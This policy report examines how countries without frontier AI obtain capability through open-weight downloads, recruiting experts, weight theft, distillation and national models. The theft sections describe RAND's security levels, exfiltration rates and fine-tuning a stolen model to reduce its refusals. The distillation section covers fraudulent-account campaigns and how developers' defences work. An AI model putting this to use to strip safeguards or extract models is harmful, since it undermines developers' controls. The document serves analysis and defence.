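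A downloaded model goes out of date quickly. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when its weights came out and 93 days behind 29 days later, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. If all developers stopped publishing weights now, an importing state would be about fifteen months behind a year later. Its engineers could narrow the gap by training the model further, but they would be unlikely to keep pace with companies that spend billions of dollars on new models.

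A downloaded model's age matters more for some tasks than for others. A model that translates documents or summarises case files well today will do so equally well in a year. In cyber defence, however, attackers will have newer models that can exploit some flaws an older model would miss. Either way, a government should store the weights of each good new release promptly, since a 1.56-terabyte model fits on a hard drive and may not remain available to download.

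## Hiring and training people who know how to build models

A state can download an open-weight model without learning how to build the next one. To build one itself, it needs people who have trained large models before or who can learn quickly.

### What experts know that papers leave out

People who have built models remember what failed, which papers mostly leave out. A team without that knowledge will waste computing power repeating the same mistakes.

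Much of the skill lies in choosing training data. Engineers have to decide which web pages to discard, how much code and mathematics to include, and whether an improvement on a small model will carry over to a large one. Developers publish little about these choices, even when they release the model's weights.

Keeping a large run going is another skill engineers learn mainly by doing it. When Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips in 2024, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. The model's error rate can also jump without warning. Engineers then have to decide whether to wait, return to an earlier saved copy, skip some data or slow the training down. A wrong guess is expensive, because renting 13,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips costs over $2 million a day at late November 2026 prices.

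Engineers can write some of this down. In 2022 Meta published the logbook of an earlier training run, which records its crashes and restarts. A newcomer can learn a good deal from it, but it covers only one model, trained on chips that are now several years old.

### Evidence from nuclear weapons

Sociologists call such skill tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi's definition of it as "knowledge that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". People usually learn it by working with someone who already has it, rather than from a document. MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) argues that it is crucial to building nuclear weapons, so if designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would partly have to reinvent the bomb.

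The Los Alamos laboratory built the first atomic bombs. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought about six people could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. Many of the hardest problems were practical, such as moulding explosives without cracks or bubbles.

The two sociologists also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers there had some of the world's fastest computers, but they said their programs only approximated reality and that it took experience to know when to trust them. A new designer needed about five years to become useful. One designer tried to write a classified textbook on the subject and failed.

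Countries that received help from an earlier programme still took longer than the United States had.

| Country | Help with weapon design from an earlier programme | Start of programme to first test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | None | 1942–1945 |
| Soviet Union | A detailed diagram and description from a spy, Klaus Fuchs | 1945–1949 |
| Britain | Over 20 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos | 1947–1952 |
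| France | None known | 1955–1960 |
| China | Shredded but legible notes left by Soviet advisers | About 1955–1964 |

The leader of the Soviet atomic bomb project recalled that his team had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments even though it had a diagram of the American bomb. Iraq bought computers, furnaces and high-speed cameras in the 1980s, but it lacked skilled staff and still had no atomic bomb in 1991.

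MacKenzie acknowledges several weaknesses in this evidence. The times in the table include the time spent making the plutonium or uranium, and they depend on how urgently each government wanted a bomb. An Israeli air raid also set Iraq back. Some designers had a motive to stress judgement, because they were defending nuclear testing against a proposed ban. The lack of tacit knowledge also did not stop any of the countries in the table, whose first tests all seem to have succeeded.

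Gilli and Gilli (2019) extend the argument to modern weapons in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*. They reason that copying is easier than inventing only if the imitator can readily build the industry it needs and the inventor's know-how spreads easily, and that the growing complexity of weapons has made both conditions harder to meet. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Imperial Germany quickly matched Britain's Dreadnought battleships, but China struggled to imitate the American F-22 fighter, even with cyber espionage.

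### Does the argument hold for AI?

A state needs experts to train a model, but it needs only operating staff to run a copied one, even if the model took hundreds of experts to create. A bomb or an aircraft built from stolen drawings may differ from the original, whereas a copy of a model's weights is exact.

Downloading Kimi K3 requires little capital or industrial capacity, but training a comparable model requires a great deal of both. Some of the scholars Gilli and Gilli criticise expected software to spread faster than other military technology because they thought it needed little of either.

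AI engineers can gain experience more easily than nuclear weapons designers could. They can train many small models and see the results within days, while nuclear tests were rare and destroyed the instruments closest to the blast. Chinese developers also publish detailed technical reports, which give new teams a better starting point than Soviet weapons designers had.

DeepSeek is the best evidence that a team can learn without much direct contact with the leading developers. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, took both his degrees at Zhejiang University and, according to CEPA, made a point of hiring researchers trained in China. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of the roughly 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's main papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, while nearly a quarter had spent time at American institutions. But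 few importing states have anything like the enormous pool of engineers DeepSeek could recruit from.

AI systems now write much of the code at the leading companies, and an importing state can use the same assistants or slightly worse open-weight ones. They should help an inexperienced team with programming, diagnosing crashes and finding relevant research. They are likely to help less with anything leading developers have kept secret, such as failed experiments. Nobody yet knows how far they can replace an expert's judgement about which experiment to run next, but this is the part of the tacit-knowledge argument most likely to weaken.

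A hired expert may also be less useful to a new employer than their record suggests. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) argues that much of what AI workers know is specific to one company's data, users and ways of working, so even skilled people may struggle to apply it elsewhere. The study is about companies that use AI, but the same is probably true of knowledge about a frontier developer's internal tools. If so, a state should get more from hiring a team that already works together than from hiring the same number of strangers.

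### Ways to bring expertise in

France got its leading developer largely through foreign companies' local offices. Google DeepMind and Meta both run research laboratories in Paris, and the three founders of Mistral worked for those companies before starting it in 2023. Those jobs gave them experience with large models that they could not easily have gained at a French university.

Foreign acquisitions tend to move control of AI companies abroad. Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014, and the American chip designer AMD bought Finland's Silo AI in 2024. Staff who stay in the country can still train others or leave to found companies, but their current work belongs to the foreign owner.

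Returning graduates have helped China considerably. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh and interned at Google Brain and Meta. CEPA reports that he turned down a job at Apple and went home. China had investors and colleagues who made it worthwhile to return, and it did not have to recruit him through a government programme.

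The United Arab Emirates had few such graduates, so it created institutions to attract foreigners. It founded the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi and hired Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor, to run it. The university has since opened laboratories in Paris and Silicon Valley, where it can employ people who don't want to move to the Gulf.

A second Emirati body, the Technology Innovation Institute, released the Falcon models in 2023, and one of them briefly led a popular ranking of open models. Engineers from LightOn, a Paris start-up, did much of the work alongside the institute's staff, but several of them left soon afterwards to found another French company. The UAE kept the models and whatever its own staff had learned, but it could no longer draw on those engineers.

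That risk applies to any state that hires abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend developing talent steadily, but they say that states without much AI of their own cannot control where experts work. Competition over pay adds to the difficulty. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which few national AI budgets could match.

### Where AI researchers are moving

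In its section on AI researchers, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives migration as net flows, meaning arrivals minus departures. The report is often cited for an 89 per cent fall since 2017 in the number of AI researchers moving to the United States. But a net flow can also fall because more people leave, so the figures don't establish that arrivals fell by that much.

More researchers were still moving to the United States than leaving it in 2025, but the net flow had fallen to 26.0, down 92 per cent from its peak of 324.6 in 2022. If the 89 per cent fall since 2017 comes from the same series, the net flow in 2017 would have been about 236.

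| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Net flow, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | +26.0 |
| India | 50,460 | −16.9 |
| Germany | 48,520 | −2.4 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | +5.2 |
| Canada | 31,450 | −7.1 |
| Saudi Arabia | 3,430 | +3.1 |
| United Arab Emirates | 3,090 | +2.6 |

The flows are 12-month averages and appear to be in people per month, because every value for 2025 is a multiple of one-twelfth. If so, the United States gained about 310 people over the year, Saudi Arabia 37 and the UAE 31. The gains equal about 1 per cent of existing researchers in each of the two Gulf states, compared with 0.14 per cent in the United States.

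The data come from Zeki, a company that has identified 658,000 people outside China who have contributed to AI research, datasets or new models. Most of them have probably never worked on a frontier model. Stanford HAI explains in an appendix that Zeki relies largely on public career histories and assumes people have not moved when their histories are out of date. Many recent moves are therefore probably missing, which would push the latest figures toward zero. Part of the American fall may disappear as people update their profiles.

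### Visas, the deemed-export rule and travel limits

American policy affects how many experts are available to other countries. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas for workers outside the country. American technology companies use these visas to hire foreign graduates. A frontier developer can afford the fee for someone it badly wants, but many universities and start-ups cannot, so importing states have a better chance of attracting people early in their careers. Canada promised to help H-1B holders move there faster. In October 2025 China introduced a visa for young scientists and engineers that does not require a job offer.

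Export law could have a much larger effect. The deemed-export rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Rozenshtein notes that the rule does not apply to citizens or permanent residents. But if the government controlled the export of model weights, an engineer on a work visa might need a licence to access their own company's weights.

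Commerce removed the general control on model weights in November 2026, but it can still impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did in June with an order that also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worried the government. In the longer term, such a control would make it very difficult for American developers to hire abroad.

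The developers don't publish their employees' nationalities, but American AI research relies heavily on immigrants. The think tank MacroPolo studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that 38 per cent of those at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, compared with 37 per cent in the United States. A strict rule would give many such people a reason to leave. The rocket scientist Qian Xuesen left the United States for China in 1955, after the US government had accused him of communist sympathies and held him for five years, and he went on to lead China's missile programme.

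China has tried to keep its experts from leaving. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. The reported measures fall short of a general travel ban, but an importing state that hopes to recruit from a Chinese developer should expect the authorities to object.

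### Experts without chips

One objection to spending heavily on people is that they can achieve little without computing power. CEPA calls compute "the deciding factor" now that Chinese and American models are close to parity. The talent figures partly support this. India and Germany each have around 50,000 AI authors and inventors, and Switzerland has more per head than any other country that Stanford HAI ranks, but none of the three hosts a frontier developer. Moonshot, which has an excellent team, expects its releases to slow if it loses its rented chips.

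Skill can reduce the computing power a project needs. DeepSeek trained V3 with about a tenth of the chip-hours that Meta had reported for its largest Llama 3.1 model five months earlier, and V3 did better on most tests. No importing state should count on matching that saving, but even a smaller one would be worth more than the salaries of the people who achieved it. Iraq's bomb programme is a warning against buying equipment without enough people who know how to use it.

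A government with money and an export licence can rent chips within months, but a doctorate takes four or five years, so it makes sense to start training people before the chips arrive. If the chips never come, many of those people will leave. Ilya Sutskever helped build a breakthrough image-recognition model at the University of Toronto in 2012. He joined Google the next year, when it bought the company he had founded with two colleagues, and co-founded OpenAI in San Francisco in 2015.

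## Theft of models and copying through their outputs

A state that cannot buy, download or build the model it wants could try to steal or copy it. It could steal the weights, which are the finished model, or trade secrets such as chip designs or training methods, which only help with building one. It could also use distillation, which means training a different and usually weaker model on the original's answers.

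### What a thief of weights would have

RAND, an American research organisation, concluded in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief with stolen weights would need only the model's architecture, meaning the way its layers fit together, and the compute to run it. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to work it out from them.

A stolen model would lack most of its supplier's controls. Anyone who stole Fable 5, for example, would also have Mythos 5, because the two differ only in their filters. The model would still refuse some requests because of its training, but the thief could reduce these refusals by training it further. A stolen model would go out of date like a downloaded one, and the thief would have to steal again to get the next version.

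There is no publicly documented case of a state stealing the weights of a frontier model. That is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The known losses are leaks by people outside the company that trained the model. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and someone posted them online about a week later. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model that Mistral had shared with early users.

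### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report defines five security levels (SL) by the attackers each should usually stop. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Thorough good practice, with weights kept only on servers |
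| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Stored weights on a completely isolated network, and eight independent layers |

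In 2024 RAND considered SL5 unachievable at the time and expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach it. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which includes requirements for AI data centres, appeared in 2026.

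Developers are still some way from that standard. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on models that companies use internally, puts them at roughly SL3. Anthropic says much the same about itself, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's document. Its protections are meant to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state attackers, whom Anthropic believes no frontier developer can currently stop. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that the company's own policy names SL4 in its recommendation for the industry.

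A model's size helps defenders because large files take longer to copy. Anthropic requires two people to approve access to weights and limits how much data can leave its systems. If a thief could move only ten megabits a second without attracting attention, copying a 1.56-terabyte file, the size of Kimi K3, would take about two weeks, which gives security staff time to notice.

Suppliers and contractors are a weaker point. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. They could use the model but did not access its weights.

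### Which states could steal weights, and which could run them

If developers are at SL3, any state that can regularly carry out operations of the fourth kind could plausibly steal their models. RAND says many of the world's intelligence agencies can do this but does not list countries. Among importing states, Russia, Israel, Britain, Iran and North Korea have well-known hacking capabilities. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends 10 to 20 per cent of its military budget on cyber operations. The FBI blamed the country for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025.

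Running one copy of a stolen model takes far fewer chips than running a national service. If the model needed four times as much memory as Kimi K3, 64 of Nvidia's H200 chips would be enough for a small team of hackers or weapons researchers. Even a heavily sanctioned state could probably smuggle in that many, but it would struggle to get the hundreds or thousands needed to serve a whole civil service.

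The states best able to run a stolen model widely have the least reason to steal one. The United Arab Emirates is getting chips in bulk, but it needs American goodwill to keep receiving them, and it can buy hosted access to most of the same models. Britain would risk its alliance with Washington by stealing a model. North Korea, by contrast, cannot buy access and has little to lose from further sanctions. Theft is therefore most attractive to states that would use the model for a few secret purposes.

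### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft from a frontier developer was of trade secrets, not model weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*, the documents described Google's own AI chips, its systems built from other AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding founded a Chinese company, Zhisuan, and told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

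In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). He upheld the trade-secret counts. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

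Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and must pay Google's costs of more than $189,000, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Both sides have appealed. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, three related companies and the start-up programme that had funded Zhisuan. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI achievements had "nothing to do with" stealing trade secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

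Someone with Ding's documents would still have needed a factory able to make advanced chips, engineers to adapt software written for Google's machines, and then a training run. A state that imports Nvidia chips gets much of the equivalent software with them. Training methods would be more useful to it, and they are harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that such knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that a brief conversation can pass some of it on. A state can also acquire it by hiring a developer's former staff, whose general skill can be difficult to separate from their old employer's secrets.

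### How a student model learns from a teacher

In distillation, the model that supplies the answers is called the teacher and the one that learns from them is the student. A language model produces text one token at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. The student's developers collect the teacher's answers to many questions and adjust the student's weights to reduce this quantity:

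loss = −log P(first token) − log P(second token) − … − log P(last token)

P is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher wrote, given the question and everything before that token. A token the student gave a 10 per cent probability adds 2.3 to the loss, and one it gave a 90 per cent probability adds 0.1. Training reduces the loss, so it makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

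Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google popularised distillation in 2015, training one model on the full list of probabilities produced by another, called the teacher. The list carries more information than the answer alone because it also shows how probable the alternatives were. A public interface usually returns only the finished text, so an outsider needs many more examples to learn the same thing. Companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions.

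A model trained on another model's answers easily picks up their style, which every answer demonstrates, but it learns only the facts that appear in them. Researchers at Berkeley showed in 2023 that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers impressed human raters but remained much weaker than ChatGPT on tasks that the training examples did not cover.

A model can learn to reason surprisingly well from another model's outputs if they show the reasoning steps and the model being trained already has the necessary knowledge. In 2025 a team led by Stanford researchers trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on 1,000 problems with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, and the resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview at competition mathematics. DeepSeek compared this method, known as distillation, with the main alternative, reinforcement learning, in which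 a model attempts problems and training rewards its successes. A Qwen model trained on about 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's R1 solved 73 per cent of the problems in a mathematics contest, compared with 47 per cent for a similar model trained by reinforcement learning.

Long tasks, such as writing a large program, are harder to learn this way. A student trained mostly on the teacher's successful attempts will make mistakes the teacher never made and has no examples of how to recover from them, so it also needs to practice the tasks itself. The teacher can generate tasks or grade the student's attempts, but the student's developers must supply the chips for this practice.

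### Anthropic's accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers from using Claude to train competing models.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
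|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools and computers, coding, data analysis and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |

Anthropic said it had traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before the company had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

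These details make the accusations fairly specific, but Anthropic did not publish the records behind them. It also competes with all three companies and campaigns for tighter export controls on China. DeepSeek had answered a similar accusation from OpenAI in 2025, telling reviewers at the journal *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. It acknowledged that its base model might have learned from AI-written text on the web.

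### How much distillation contributes

Anthropic argued in February that Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on what they extract from American models. The number of exchanges alone isn't enough to tell whether this is true. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges were about 16 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen, and DeepSeek's 150,000 were less than a fifth of that number. But the Stanford result shows that a few well-chosen examples can have a large effect.

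Copying a model through its outputs is appealing partly because it is cheap. If each of MiniMax's exchanges contained 3,000 tokens of output, the total of 39 billion tokens would cost about $1.6 million at the list price of Fable 5.2, or roughly 1 per cent of what MiniMax spent on research and development compute in a year. The Claude models available at the time were cheaper than Fable 5.2.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a former ByteDance researcher who said Chinese developers use distillation to avoid building their own systems for producing training data. The paper estimates that the United States could secure a 12-to-24-month lead if it stopped both distillation and China's access to restricted chips, but it does not estimate the effect of stopping distillation alone. It argues that compute is the most important ingredient and that effective distillation requires a good deal of it.

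Recent evidence is mixed on how much developers depend on distillation. American efforts against it have reportedly delayed Z.ai's next flagship model, but Moonshot came closer to the best closed models with Kimi K3.1 Pro after Anthropic had strengthened its defences. Either Moonshot needed little from Claude by then, or it got around the defences, or it distilled other models. The evidence suggests that distillation saves a capable developer time and money, especially on reasoning and coding, but nobody outside these companies has measured how much of their progress it explains.

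To use distillation, an importing state needs a base model to improve, chips, and people who can run the training. It has little reason to copy a closed model in secret, because it can use an open-weight teacher instead. DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows distillation, and a state that runs the teacher itself can see its full output probabilities. If Chinese developers did learn from Claude, importing states have already received some of the benefit by downloading the resulting models.

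### Measures against distillation in 2026

Developers look for large volumes of similar requests from linked accounts and share their findings with each other and with cloud companies. Anthropic has also tightened identity checks for students, researchers and start-ups, because many of the fraudulent accounts used discounted or special programmes for these groups.

Developers can also make a model's answers less useful for training. Since Claude Opus 4, Anthropic has by default shown users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. With Fable 5, it also began using a smaller model to shorten the comments Fable writes between uses of a tool. To test these defences, Anthropic trained base models on Claude's transcripts. The defences clearly reduced how much these models improved at coding and cyberattack tasks, but the results in biology were mixed. *Anthropic's August 2026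 Risk Report* quotes the company as saying that the defences are "not yet highly robust" against someone deliberately trying to bypass them.

Such measures can also affect honest customers. When Fable 5 came out on 9 June, Anthropic rerouted requests that resembled distillation to the older Opus 4.8 without telling users, although it told them when it rerouted requests for other reasons. Researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days later, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). A ministry that uses Claude to prepare thousands of examples in its own language could plausibly trigger the same filter.

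The law on distillation is unsettled. By mid-May the White House's science office had published a memo on the practice, and a House committee had unanimously approved a bill against it. Anthropic asked Congress to clarify that "distillation attacks" are illegal, which suggests that existing law is unclear. The remedy for breaking a supplier's terms is a civil lawsuit, but an American company would struggle to enforce a judgment against a foreign government.

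### Weights in a partner's data centre

Partnering with an AI developer reduces a state's motive to steal a model but can also give it the opportunity. To run a model in a data centre in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI has to load the model's weights onto machines there. American companies may run the machines, but the host government controls the police, the electricity supply and entry to the country. RAND's security levels mostly assume a foreign state acting secretly from a distance. RAND warns that weights are significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services are willing to use state power on their own soil.

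Each additional site also adds to the total risk. If every site had an independent 2 per cent chance of losing the weights in a given year, a developer with one site would face a 2 per cent risk, and one with ten sites would face 18 per cent:

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 0.18

Those numbers are illustrative, and real sites differ. In its August risk report, Anthropic expects its exposure to grow as it uses more compute providers with uneven security.

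A developer can limit the danger by keeping its newest models at home and running older ones abroad. It can also use confidential computing, which can protect the weights from the host government and a customer's data from the operator. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured it, although in mid-2024 they did not consider it ready for everyday use with AI models. The partner government also has some reason not to steal a model, since it could expect to lose its chip supply if caught.

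Refusing to share models also gives others more reason to steal them. The same risk report notes that weights become more tempting to steal as developers close off other ways of extracting a model's abilities. The June order against Anthropic presumably made theft more tempting to some governments too. Dependable access to models on American servers would reduce the motive without placing the weights abroad, although the customer could still be cut off again.

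If a thief published a stolen frontier model, every state with enough chips could run it. American hosting companies would presumably refuse to offer it, and using it openly would be awkward for an American ally, but no developer or government could recall the copies. A state that had stolen the weights would have good reason to keep them secret, to hide the theft and preserve its advantage. A disgruntled employee or a criminal group, the kinds of attacker SL3 is supposed to stop, might have no such reason.

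## Building national and shared models from imported parts

Most national AI models combine several imports. K2 Think, which the United Arab Emirates released in September 2025, began as an open-weight model from China's Alibaba. Staff at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, many of them recruited abroad, trained it further, and the public version ran on chips from the American company Cerebras. For the next version, in January 2026, the university replaced Alibaba's model with a base model it had trained itself, but it still needed foreign chips.

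### Adapting a model or training one from the start

Engineers adapting a model first choose an open-weight base, check its licence and test how well it handles the local language. They collect text in that language and continue the base model's training on it. Then they train it on questions and good answers that local speakers have written or checked, and test the result. They may also have to change the tokenizer, the software that divides text into the pieces a model processes. A tokenizer designed mainly for English can split a Tamil or Burmese word into many pieces, which makes answers slower and more expensive.

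A team that trains from the start has to do most of this too, but first it has to assemble trillions of tokens of text, run small trials to choose a design, and complete the main training run. The difference in computing cost is enormous. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for every token. In 2025 AI Singapore, a national research programme, adapted one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which has 32 billion weights, using about 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text:

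6 × 32 billion × 100 billion ≈ 1.9 × 10^22 operations

Alibaba trained the base model on about 36 trillion tokens, 360 times as many as the adaptation used. At the late-November 2026 price of renting Nvidia's B300 chips, the adaptation would cost about $40,000 and the original run about $14 million. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that an adapted national model costs single-digit millions of dollars in total, so most of the money presumably goes on staff, data, testing and failed attempts.

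Unlike a team that adapts an existing model, a team that trains one from scratch chooses all its own data and can repeat the work, but it still needs imported chips. It can also be hard to decide whether a model counts as a team's own. In January 2026, South Korea dropped the internet company Naver from its national project, partly because Naver had used Alibaba's weights in the component that processes images.

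Some programmes have switched between training their own models and adapting foreign ones. Singapore trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch, then moved to adapting Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. India's Sarvam adapted a Mistral model in 2025, then released its own in 2026. *AI 3강에 9.4조 쏟는 한국…경쟁국 전략은* (김, 2026) reports that Japan's Sakana AI, which used to combine or adapt foreign models, is now developing a base model called Sawara.

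### Results of six national models

| Model | Starting point | Compute | Performance at the time | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B, UAE, September 2023 | Trained from the start | Up to 4,096 Nvidia A100s rented from Amazon | About 70 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge; GPT-4 scored 86 | Free download, with no reliable count of users |
| Apertus 70B, Switzerland, September 2025 | Trained from the start | Up to 4,096 Nvidia GH200s in a national supercomputer | About level with Llama 3.1 70B, then 13 months old, on general tests | Research, and a service from the telecoms company Swisscom |
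| K2 Think, UAE, September 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 | Cerebras chips for the public service | 81 per cent in a mathematics contest, by its developers' count; GPT-5 scored 95 | Free public chatbot |
| SEA-LION v4, Singapore, 2025 | Gemma 3 and Qwen3 | About 10^22 operations for the Qwen version | Strong for its size in Southeast Asian languages | Indonesia's GoTo built a model on earlier versions |
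| Sarvam 105B, India, February 2026 | Trained from the start | The government had allotted Sarvam 4,096 Nvidia H100s | Ahead of DeepSeek's R1, then 13 months old, on most tests, according to Sarvam | Indian-language services, including in health and education |
| Motif 3, South Korea, August 2026 | Trained from the start | About 768 Nvidia B200s from the government | 47 on an international index, tenth in the world | Dropped from the national project |

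Developers' own figures can overstate how well their models perform. Researchers at ETH Zurich re-examined K2 Think and found that its developers had trained it on some of the problems used to test it and had compared it unfairly with other models. In the researchers' tests, it did no better than other open models of similar size.

If the comparisons in the table are fair, Apertus was about 16 months behind the frontier at release and Sarvam's model about 17. Each rough estimate adds the age of the older model with matching performance to Raschka's estimate of how far that model lagged behind the frontier.

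None of the first five shows clear progress toward the frontier. Falcon 180B was closer to GPT-4 than most later national models have been to the leading models of their time, but the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute then turned to much smaller models. SEA-LION's developers wanted a model that handled Southeast Asian languages well, not one that competed with the leaders, and a small improvement on Gemma or Qwen can be useful for that purpose.

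India's government is still backing a variety of models. By August 2026 it had chosen 20 model projects from 506 proposals. Of those 20, 12 were for large models that handle several kinds of data and eight were for small language models. The small models may be easier to justify because they are cheaper to run and foreign developers have less reason to build them.

### South Korea's attempt to catch up

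South Korea has the best claim to have narrowed its gap with the frontier. Its national model project, started in June 2025, aimed to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The government lends chips to competing teams and eliminates some teams in each round.

Four teams reached the second evaluation. All scored above 31 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several difficult tests, and the start-up Motif Technologies scored 47. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that the science ministry ranked Motif's model first outside the United States and China. The ministry also said the gap between the Korean teams' models and the world's best had narrowed since the first round.

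That may be true, but the target was probably still some way off. A score of 47 would meet it only if the best model in the world scored below 50, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 57 in February on the version of the index then in use. The other Korean models were further behind. The ministry awarded up to 25 points for results on the index. Motif received 11.9, and the four teams averaged 9.48 (서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*). If the ministry calculated these points by dividing each index score by four, the average index score was about 38.

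The government then eliminated Motif. Three-quarters of the marks came from elsewhere, including Korean tests, expert reviews and user trials, and the judges thought the other models were easier to put to use. SK Telecom already had large commercial deployments. Upstage plans to spread its model through Daum, a Korean web portal (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*). This was a reasonable choice for a government that wants Korean companies to use the models, but it meant dropping the team closest to the frontier.

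The chips on loan were few for such an ambitious target. The 768 B200s, apparently for each team, would take nearly six months at 40 per cent of their maximum speed to perform 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. The ministry planned to provide about 1,000 in the second half of 2026.

By autumn, Korean officials had acknowledged that Anthropic's Mythos and other advances had changed the competition. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the government will continue the original project but start a separate frontier programme in March 2027, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion). *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won of this is for 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won is for training data, and that participating companies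 must match the government's investment.

The new programme aims to compete with the leading Chinese open models, which is more realistic than trying to match the best closed ones. Its public budget is about 25 times what the Chinese developer MiniMax spent on research and development compute in a year, but about a third of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Even if each new chip were as powerful as ten H100s, the cluster would have about 7 per cent of the capacity of xAI's Colossus 2.

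Korean experts have doubts about running both programmes. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to choose the frontier model if it succeeds, which would leave little reason to continue the older project. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to define its goal and timetable first, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different".

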